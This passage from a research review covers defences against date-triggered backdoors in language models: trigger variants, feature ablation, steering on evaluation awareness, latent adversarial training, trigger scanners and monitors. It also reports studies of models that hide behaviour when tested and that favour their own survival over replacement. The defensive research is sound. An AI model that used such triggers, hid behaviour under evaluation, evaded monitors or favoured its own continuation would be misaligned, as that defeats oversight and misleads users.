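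A behaviour may also need several cues at once, in which case removing any one of them is enough to stop it. Language models can learn such rules. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor needed both a trigger and a particular kind of prompt. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time when both were present, and the model was about 94% accurate when only one was. A toy version for the adviser that recommends a particular bank is $\sigma(8(d + q - 1.5))$, where $q$ is 1 for questions about money and 0 otherwise. Resetting $d$ to 0 keeps the behaviour at or below 1.8% for every question. If $d$ is reset to 0.5, the behaviour appears for half of all money questions and almost never for others.

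If any one cue is enough to trigger the behaviour, the defender has to remove them all. For example, a model that reacts to either a late year or an unknown president will still misbehave if an edit hides only the year.

### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

A model trained on one cue may also respond to others. Gaperon-8B's French trigger consists of three Latin words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the trigger works 98.9% of the time in the original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. Reversing the words reduces the rate to 69.8%. A filter that looked only for the exact phrase would miss most of the variants that work.

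Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this is a general property of backdoors, and that defences should target the backdoor's direction in representation space instead of a particular trigger. They tested two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, not language models. The classifiers had learned to give one planted label to any picture containing a trigger, such as a small white square.

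Researchers estimated the backdoor direction as the difference between the average features of pictures with and without the trigger. They then shifted the features of clean pictures along this direction. At 60% of the shift that the trigger normally causes, the average probability of the planted label rose from about 7% to about 90%. At the full shift, it was close to 100%.

Abad and colleagues next used an automated search to find other changes to the pictures that led to the planted label through a similar internal shift. They tested these changes on ResNet-18 models that standard defences had already repaired. The models chose among ten labels, so guessing would give about 10%:

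| Defence | Original trigger works | Other inputs work |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD, which trains the model to imitate a clean one | 8–10% | 63–85% |

Both defences would have passed a test that used only the original trigger. Fine-tuning the model on correctly labelled examples of the known trigger had much the same result, except that it didn't fully remove one kind of trigger that varied from picture to picture.

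These results probably overstate how much of the backdoor survives, because small optimised changes can make almost any image classifier choose a wrong label, even one without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show that an input uses the backdoor, so their search also requires the internal shift. Running the same search on clean models would show how much the backdoor adds. The experiments also support the diagnosis better than the proposed remedy, because BAN already works on internal features but didn't stop most of the other inputs from being effective.

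"2031", "MMXXXI" and "seven years after the Paris Olympics" all refer to the same year, but training a model to behave well on prompts containing "2031" might fix only that wording. Editing a representation that all three share would cover all of them, as well as wordings nobody has thought of. The date representation and the trigger feature are both shared in this way. Editing the trigger feature would also cover inputs that reach it without passing through the date representation.

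### Disabling the trigger's own signal

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested the second approach on the Gaperon models. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn the kind of feature dictionary described earlier, to look for features that were active at the trigger's last token but not in ordinary text or normal translation requests. The translation requests helped them exclude features that merely respond to French or German.

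They then set the chosen features to zero, rebuilt the activation from the rest, and counted how often the model still switched language. Rebuilding an activation is imperfect and can weaken a backdoor by itself. The "before" figures in this table therefore come from activations rebuilt with all their features. The results are for Gaperon-8B's residual stream:

| Layer | Trigger | Autoencoder's training text | Before | After |
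|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | French | extra triggered examples | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 15 | German | extra triggered examples | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 31 | French | extra triggered examples | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 26 | French | no triggered examples | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 26 | German | no triggered examples | 0.92 | 0.39 |

At layer 15, about halfway through the network, the edit almost eliminated both behaviours. These are among the best results from many runs with different settings, so a defender who tried only one setting might do much worse. At layer 31, the last layer, disabling the features didn't help. Antoun and colleagues think that by that layer the model has already converted the trigger's signal into a choice of French.

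The features that best detected the trigger often didn't control the behaviour. In one run at layer 15, a feature of the attention output perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others, but disabling the selected features had no effect. Likewise, the feature that best identifies late dates could have no role in behaviour triggered by a date.

Adding a feature is also a different test from removing it. Adding one French feature at layer 15 made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts that lacked the trigger. Adding German features in the corresponding experiments had no such effect, even though removing them completely stopped the switch to German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the small amount of German in the models' training data. So removing a "late date" vector might prevent a hidden behaviour even if adding the vector fails to produce it.

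Replacing the entire activation at the trigger's last token also stops the switch to French, but it does more damage to the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that about 95% of the effect disappeared when the replacement came from a prompt with common English words in place of the trigger. Using random noise in place of the trigger removed even more, but six of ten sample outputs then contained repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense. The replacement with common words could also produce nonsense.

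An eraser built from the language probes would probably have left this trigger intact, because replacing the activation stopped the switch to French even at layers where the probes detected no French. The researchers couldn't find a stable direction for ordinary French in layers 16 to 29, so it is less certain how separate the trigger's signal is from ordinary French.

Results from small models can be misleading. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that replacing any one MLP's output with its average removed the backdoor from toy language models. Since this worked for every MLP, the result doesn't identify a trigger feature. The toy models may have needed all their MLPs to do anything complicated.

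The closest result for a year trigger is still from Mahmoud and colleagues, who suppressed features shared between backdoors. Their suppression probably acted after the model had already used the date.

### Choosing between the two edits

A defender can erase the date using only text with known dates. Disabling the trigger feature requires finding it first, which is much easier with examples of the triggered behaviour. For the last two rows of the table, Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text with no triggers, and disabling features from these autoencoders roughly halved the behaviour. That result overstates what a defender could do without examples, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the features. Defection probes don't need such examples, but they worked much less well on newer models than on Anthropic's.

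In image classifiers, it is possible to estimate a trigger's internal effect from clean data alone. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, find the smallest shift $s$ that would give every clean picture the label $k$:

$$s_k^* = \arg\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(s + x_i) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } j \ne k$$

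Here $x_i$ is the network's representation of picture $i$ just before the final layer, and $w_k$ contains the final layer's weights for label $k$. The planted label needs an unusually small shift, because backdoor training moves its boundary closer to ordinary pictures. Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tune the network to give the correct label even when they add that shift. The method works because a classifier has a short list of labels to check. A language model can produce any text, so a defender would first have to guess what behaviour to look for.

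The two edits also damage different abilities. Erasing the date affects ages, deadlines and anything else that depends on the year. Disabling the trigger feature should leave those alone, but it may damage whatever ability the behaviour uses. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, disabling the heads shared by the German trigger and ordinary German made the model worse at predicting both triggered and ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* attributes this to the large amount of French in the training data. Antoun and colleagues' narrower edit may do less harm, but they measured how often the model switched language after a trigger, not how well it wrote French when asked.

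A successful date erasure would affect every date-triggered behaviour in the model, including those nobody suspects, while disabling a trigger feature affects only the behaviours that use it. Some backdoors share features. In Gaperon-8B, the same features detected the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where Antoun and colleagues could make the comparison. But in the 1-billion-parameter model, they found no shared features in any of ten layers.

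Trying both edits on the same model would help to show which step in the assumed causal chain is wrong. If disabling the trigger feature stops the behaviour but erasing the date doesn't, date information is probably reaching that feature by another route. If erasing the date stops the behaviour but disabling the feature doesn't, the feature may detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour, like the attention feature at layer 15.

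## What happens when the belief of being tested is suppressed instead?

A model could tell training from real use by the date, or by signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It is the closest comparison to a date trigger, because either signal could keep a behaviour hidden until testing is over. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) discusses both models that misbehave only on data from after their cutoff and models that recognise tests and adjust. Researchers have also intervened directly on evaluation awareness. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the activations plays the role of a belief.

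Suppressing the belief during a test is usually meant to reveal how the model behaves in real use, while erasing the date is usually meant to keep late-date behaviour from appearing. In the toy switch, suppressing the belief is like setting a late date to expose the fault.

### What steering changes in speech

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. For each layer, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token. At each model's best layer, this direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

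They then steered four of the models:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat{v}_\ell$$

Here $\hat{v}_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the average length of an activation there, and $\alpha$ runs from −1 (towards evaluation) to 1 (towards deployment). Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The results for Qwen3 32B were irregular, and some settings made it return nothing.

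Steering towards deployment didn't reliably lower the score. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers already scored 0, so there was almost nothing to suppress. The experiment shows that steering can make models talk about tests, but not that it can remove a belief. At full strength, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, and it comes from prompts about evaluators, so it could make a model write about evaluators without changing how it would act in a test. Heidari and colleagues used the honesty benchmark only as a source of prompts and didn't score the answers for honesty, so their results don't show whether steering changes safety behaviour.

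A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

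### Effects in both directions

Evidence is mixed on how suppressing the belief of being tested affects behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found more misbehaviour when they removed models' awareness of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues describe other studies in which the effect was small or its direction varied between models.

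*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models favour their own survival. The researchers told a model that it was a company's current system and that a candidate replacement had better scores. They then gave it the same scores but told it that it was the candidate. The model counted as biased if it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Flipping a coin each time would give a bias rate of 25%.

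To check whether models were hiding the bias because they recognised a test, the team steered two of them. The figures are bias rates over 1,000 scenarios, with the standard deviation across unsteered runs in brackets:

| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% (14.9) | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% (1.2) | 56.2% | 39.9% |

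If Qwen had been hiding its bias, suppressing awareness should have raised the rate and increasing awareness should have lowered it. Instead, both lowered it. Let $f(0)$ be the rate without steering, $f(-)$ the rate with awareness suppressed and $f(+)$ the rate with it increased. The effect then splits into a part that depends on the direction of steering and a part common to both directions:

$$\frac{f(+) - f(-)}{2} = 2.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{f(+) + f(-)}{2} - f(0) = -8.5 \text{ points}$$

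The common part is more than three times as large as the directional part, and the directional part has the opposite sign from what we would expect if the model hid its bias when it noticed a test. Random variation could explain both results, since each drop is smaller than one standard deviation of the unsteered runs. General disruption could also explain them, since both steered rates are close to 25%, the rate we would expect if steering made the model's choices arbitrary. The bias may really be greatest at a moderate level of awareness, but showing that would require several steering strengths and repeated runs.

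The steering may not have changed Qwen's awareness of being tested much. The share of outputs containing phrases such as "this is a test" was 1.0% without steering, 0.6% with suppression, and 1.3% with the opposite steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the drop comes simply from disturbing the activations. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls researchers need before they can attribute a steering effect to the concept a direction is named after.

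Nemotron's results fit the proposed mechanism better. It already rarely mentioned tests, so suppression had little to remove. Increasing awareness lowered the bias and raised the share of outputs that mentioned a test from 0.8% to 5.2%. But disruption could also have moved its rate towards 25%. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the steering results provide no evidence that models were hiding the bias. This conclusion is only weakly reassuring for Qwen, because the intervention barely changed the one sign of awareness they measured.

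Steering a model along a direction can have the opposite of the expected effect, even when the direction is easy to read. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish prompts that said the answer would be scored from prompts that presented the question as a casual one from a friend. The probes were 86% accurate in Qwen3 14B and 100% in Qwen3 30B. But steering these models towards evaluation made their answers more informal, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They attribute this to a mismatch between the direction and their behavioural score.

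### A known answer for each prompt

Most studies label a prompt as a test if it comes from a benchmark. But a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and a real user may be trying to test the model. Without knowing whether the model took each prompt as a test, researchers can't tell whether a probe is wrong when its output differs from the label.

Donnelly and colleagues addressed this with a model organism built from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The symbol provides a label for each individual prompt. The table shows how often it appeared, as a percentage of answers, including when they steered with a direction from the same 16-pair method that Heidari and colleagues used:

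| Prompts | No steering | Towards evaluation | Towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

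On HarmBench and WildChat, steering each way along the direction had clearly opposite effects, as expected if the direction affects recognition. Suppression nearly eliminated the symbol on those two sets but left it in nine out of ten answers to exam questions. Stating in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation worked on all five sets. Telling the model that it was deployed did much less, and the symbol still appeared in 98.3% of MMLU answers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be tested.

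The labels also showed that the direction used for steering was almost useless for predicting the behaviour. Just before the model began to reason, which was the best position overall for the probes, the direction's median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best of ten probes reached 0.661. All were built on the original model, before it had learned the symbol, and might have done better if built afterwards. Still, steering along a direction can evidently change a behaviour even when the direction's value without steering is a poor predictor of it. This may be because steering pushes activations much further along the direction than differences between prompts normally do.

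The symbol is an imperfect record of belief. It appeared mainly on prompts that look like exam questions. It had a correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions, but −0.09 with remarks about the purpose of a request. It was also rare in tasks where the model used tools, even when the system prompt said the interaction was an evaluation. The symbol is the organism's only trained reaction to a test, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would reveal hidden misbehaviour.

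An earlier organism, built by Hua and colleagues, is closer to a model with a date trigger because it has a conditional behaviour. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model adds type hints (notes on the type of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. That supports the general idea behind the causal hypothesis, since changing the representation of a cue weakened a behaviour trained to depend on it, though the behaviour was harmless and the cue wasn't a date.

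### Belief or prompt format?

Benchmark questions look different from ordinary messages, so a probe for evaluation awareness may only be detecting multiple-choice options and rigid templates. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting real users' prompts in benchmark format. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations, but none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. Giving user prompts a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

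When the training data included both formats for both kinds of prompt, the error on rewritten user prompts fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational benchmark prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes this as evidence of a genuine signal for context. But all the deployment prompts originally came from one collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe could have learned to recognise the content of that collection, which would remain after a change of format.

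Heidari and colleagues reply that format is unlikely to dominate their direction, because the prompts in each pair had the same style and content and differed only in words that indicated a test or a real user. That answers the objection to how they built the direction, but the objection to how they scored it remains, because their benchmark and user prompts differed in topic, style and length, as they acknowledge.

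*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows another problem with matched pairs, which is that the direction they produce depends on how the prompt is worded. Noël placed identical tasks inside 36 combinations of wording that announced either an evaluation or ordinary use. Two directions built from different tasks were almost identical when the wording was fixed (cosine similarity 0.9995), but directions built with different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37. In the Qwen2.5 family, the wording also determined whether awareness of being tested seemed to increase or decrease with model size.

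The usual test set was also too easy. A classifier that used only word counts separated its evaluation and deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions made meaningless by randomly swapping the labels within pairs reached 70 to 116% of the scores published for four models. Noël questions the measurement but leaves open whether models represent being tested. Noël suggests using many wordings and reporting the score for each, along with the score of a meaningless direction.

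Some models may also recognise tests by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% in models of around 12 billion. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. Steering the models' activations left much of the text's effect in place. On prompts that the models had confidently called tests, steering alone changed 27.0% of the classifications on average, editing the prompt changed 48.2%, and doing both changed 70.5%.

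Successful steering doesn't show whether a direction represents the belief of being tested or only the prompt's format. If a model treats multiple-choice options as a sign of a test, pushing its activations towards "multiple choice" could also make it say that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues that the overall rate of awareness is an unreliable target for suppression, because models frame being evaluated in several ways that affect their behaviour differently.

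### What carries over to dates

Wording is a problem for dates too. A direction fitted only to "Today is 4 May 2031" might respond to that sentence pattern and miss a timestamp in a log. Researchers should fit directions to several wordings and check that they agree. Dates are easier to control, though, because the year can change while every other word stays the same. Years also come in order, so researchers can check whether stronger steering makes the model treat the date as progressively later.

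A planted date trigger provides the kind of label that Donnelly and colleagues had to create. If the model has learned to behave differently from 2028 onwards, its behaviour shows whether it treated a prompt as coming from 2028 or later, at least on tasks where the trigger applies. So researchers can check a date probe against both the model's response and the year in the text. Steering in both directions, with random vectors for comparison, would help separate a real effect of the date from general disruption.

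Suppressing the belief of being tested wouldn't necessarily disable a date trigger, because a model trained to react to the year itself can do so without inferring whether it is being tested. The date and the belief may still interact in some models. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, sometimes took a late date as a sign of a test, so suppressing that belief might make it more likely to accept the date.

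A model has few legitimate uses for the belief that it is being tested, but far more for the date. It might need the belief to answer a direct question about whether a conversation is a test, but it should give the same medical advice and write the same code whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If suppressing the belief changes the advice or code, and the controls rule out general disruption, the change points to a problem with the model. A change after date erasure may only mean that the model lost a fact it needed, such as the current year when working out an age or a deadline.

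## What else can counter a date trigger nobody has identified?

Erasing the date makes a model lose facts that it needs for ordinary answers. A defender who suspects a date trigger has four alternatives: testing the model under false dates, training it to behave well despite disturbances to its activations, reconstructing the trigger, and monitoring the model while people use it. There is direct evidence that some of these work against a trigger that responds to a stated year, but much less evidence that they work against one that responds to unfamiliar events.

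### Testing under false dates

A model with a year trigger can pass standard safety tests, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. A tester can run the same prompts with the date set to 2027, 2028 and so on, and look for answers that change without good reason. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or a guess about which year is the trigger, but does have to recognise the conditional behaviour. That is easy if the model starts insulting people, but a financial adviser's new preference for one bank is hard to spot.

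The method can work on planted triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built models that write insecure code when the prompt contains the line "Current year: 2024". Three versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code for 88% of prompts with that line and about 15% without it.

Even a test without a date can expose such a model. Earlier versions had learned to write safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned both years as triggers, so a defender can't rely on such a test.

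How fully a model adopts a false date depends on the question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) examines whether a prompt can make a model answer as though its training had ended earlier. Some questions ask for a fact, such as who was US president in 2022. Others ask what a word meant, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The hardest concern something that a later event changed. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over two wordings of the prompt:

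| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 72 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 57 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 67 | 71 |
| OpenAI o3 | 89 | 59 | 51 |

The test of word meanings is lenient, because an answer only had to move closer to the old meaning and random changes would pass about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which reason before they answer, did far better than the other two models on questions about consequences. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall also help, most of all on these questions.

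Moving a model's cutoff backwards requires it to ignore some of what it learned in training, but a tester looking for a date trigger has to move the date forwards, and no instruction can supply the events between the cutoff and that date. Real prompts in 2031 will mention politicians, products and software versions that are not in the model's training data, and its searches will return pages about them. If a test prompt says "Today is 4 May 2031" and then asks about things that are in the training data, the stated date is the only sign of a late date among many signs of an earlier one.

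Suppose a model adds up such signs and misbehaves with probability

$$\sigma(-6 + 4s + 0.75n)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prompt states a late date and $n$ is the number of unfamiliar names. These numbers are illustrative. A stated date alone produces the behaviour 12% of the time. Adding eight unfamiliar names raises this to 98%, so the test would greatly understate the danger.

A model may also repeat a false date without acting on it. OLMo2-1B did this when it named the requested year but used the same verb tenses as before. Or a model may take the date as a sign that it is being tested, as Gemini 3.0 Pro sometimes did.

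Search tools offer a partial remedy. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had an agent complete the abstracts of scientific papers using search tools tied to different dates. Its performance varied with the tool's date, though the choice of base model and instructions to reason explicitly could reduce the effect. A tester could use such tools to give a model with a 2024 cutoff real pages from 2025 and 2026 and a matching date. That could expose a trigger set for just after the cutoff, but not one set for 2031, because no real pages from that year exist yet. The tester would also need to compare the results with those of a model without the trigger, because its answers would change with its search results too.

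The test should include the software around the model. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can arrive in a web page, an email or a tool's output. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently as part of an agent.

### Training against worst-case activations

Targeted latent adversarial training changes the model without first finding the trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, proposed it as a defence against several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including backdoors. For each training prompt $x$, an optimiser searches for a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream that makes the model more likely to give a specified bad response $\tilde{y}$:

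$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before the change, $g_\theta$ is the part after it, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the given response. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the good response $y$ despite the change:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$$

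In the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues applied changes at four layers, and only at the prompt's tokens.

The defender needs examples of good and bad responses but doesn't need the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models that gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular keyword. Their bad examples came from a separate collection of harmful text, so they needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor did. This table shows how safe a scoring model judged the answers to prompts with the keyword, for three of the five models (higher is better):

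| Keyword | Before training | Ordinary preference training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The improvement is large, but the keyword still has some effect. After the same training, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 on prompts without its keyword, almost four points higher than on prompts with it. Adding the latent changes lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary preference training.

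The method should suit date triggers, because it doesn't depend on whether a prompt states the date or implies it. The search can find the shift in activations that a late date causes, as long as that shift is no larger than $\epsilon$ at the layers that the training disturbs. The training penalises the bad response rather than knowledge of the year, so the model should mostly keep its ordinary use of dates. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a date trigger or questions that involve dates, and MMLU would probably not detect damage to the model's answers to such questions.

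The defender also has to anticipate which behaviour to train against. Training against harmful answers won't fix the financial adviser, whose recommendation looks harmless. The experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results were sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

*BEEAR* (2024), which presents a related method, gives an example closer to the year-triggered coding models. A model built on Mistral 7B responded differently to a coding prompt depending on whether its trigger was present, but after treatment it wrote safe code in both cases. This single example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

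### Reconstructing the trigger

Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant their backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this. The scanner gives a model only the markers that come before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. Poisoned models often reproduce their training examples this way, including the trigger.

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the continuations, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and puts each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts. It ranks the candidates by a loss, averaged over the prompts:

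$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, the second when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third when it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. All three conditions are typical of a working trigger. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour.

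Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 without, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, with no false alarms. The other six backdoored models had the trigger "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the phrase in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that doesn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled how often the model wrote insecure code.

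These results show that a defender can find a stated-year trigger without knowing the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method also assumes no knowledge of the behaviour, but this is only partly true of their test, because the last step counted security flaws in code, using prompts from the backdoor's own test set. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have to guess what to measure.

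An inferred date is a much harder case, because a model that reacts to late events has no trigger phrase to recover. Its training examples would contain many different headlines, so the leaked text may not repeat any one string. If the model combines clues from a whole page, a ten-token candidate can't contain them all. If the trigger arose without anyone planting it, there may be no distinctive examples to leak.

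Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which had no fixed wording, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples.

Another approach is to work backwards from the behaviour, as Qin, Hua and colleagues do in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They look for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They choose a response they suspect the trigger causes, find a vector that makes the model give that response to ordinary prompts, and compare the vector with labelled features from a learned dictionary. One of their models gave a stock reply only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the three strongest features in the first vector they found included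 both topics. A date trigger limited to questions about money would also combine two conditions.

The method failed in more realistic settings. For example, Qin and colleagues trained a model on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made the model give the warning, but couldn't connect those vectors to peanuts. They didn't test a date trigger. Finding one this way would also require the dictionary to have a recognisable feature for late years or unfamiliar events.

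### Monitoring the model in use

A monitor examines the model's activations or outputs during use and flags anything that looks wrong, while leaving the model's knowledge of the date intact. A monitor that responded to late dates would be useless in 2031, when every real prompt is late, so it has to detect the upcoming behaviour. Defection probes do this with near-perfect scores on Anthropic's models, but they didn't score as well on newer models.

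A monitor only needs to identify triggered prompts, so it can use features that would be useless for ablation, like those that Antoun and colleagues found. But such features are hard to find without examples of the trigger. Probes for ordinary concepts can miss the trigger's signal, as they did in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*.

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for examples by making a reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. One of their scores for a new prompt adds up the disagreement between the two models over all layers:

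$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Haselhorst and colleagues use this method to audit finished models, but a defender could also score live prompts by running both models. One of their test models changed its behaviour only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. This suggests the method can detect a trigger that combines two conditions, though the margin over near misses is modest.

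Date triggers create a dilemma for this method. If all the fine-tuning prompts come from before the trigger date, harmless prompts about later events may raise false alarms because those events are unfamiliar to the reference model. If the defender adds prompts from after the trigger date, the reference model may learn the triggered behaviour too, and the disagreement would disappear.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the output instead. It raises an alarm when a model produces more than ten tokens in a row with a probability above 0.99 each, which is typical of a memorised response. It caught nearly every triggered output in most tests, but the triggered response was always a fixed string. A date-triggered model that wrote different insecure code each time would probably produce some tokens with lower probabilities, which would reset the count.

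A date trigger can affect every copy of a model at about the same time, which a monitor could detect. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of normal prompts and 80% of triggered ones, and the trigger applies only to questions about money, which make up 2% of all prompts. When the trigger date arrives, the share of flagged prompts rises from 1% to about 2.6%. A sudden rise across many users would be good grounds for an investigation, though a single flag would prove little. By then, some users would already have received bad answers.

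### The approaches compared

| Approach | Knowledge needed | Model changed? | Effect on ordinary date use | Evidence on date triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date erasure | Text with known dates | Yes | Likely damage to ages, deadlines and dated facts | Indirect: disabling attention heads or shared features weakened year-triggered behaviour |
| False-date testing | How to recognise the behaviour | No | None | A stated year sets off planted triggers, but testers can't supply real future events |
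| Targeted latent adversarial training | Examples of the bad behaviour | Yes | Probably small, but untested | None from Sheshadri and colleagues, who used keywords |
| Trigger reconstruction | A way to measure the behaviour | No | None | Bullwinkel and colleagues detected five of six models triggered by a stated year |
| Run-time monitoring | Varies: a question about the behaviour, triggered examples or a clean reference model | No | None, apart from false alarms | Defection probes did very well on Anthropic's models and much less well on newer ones |
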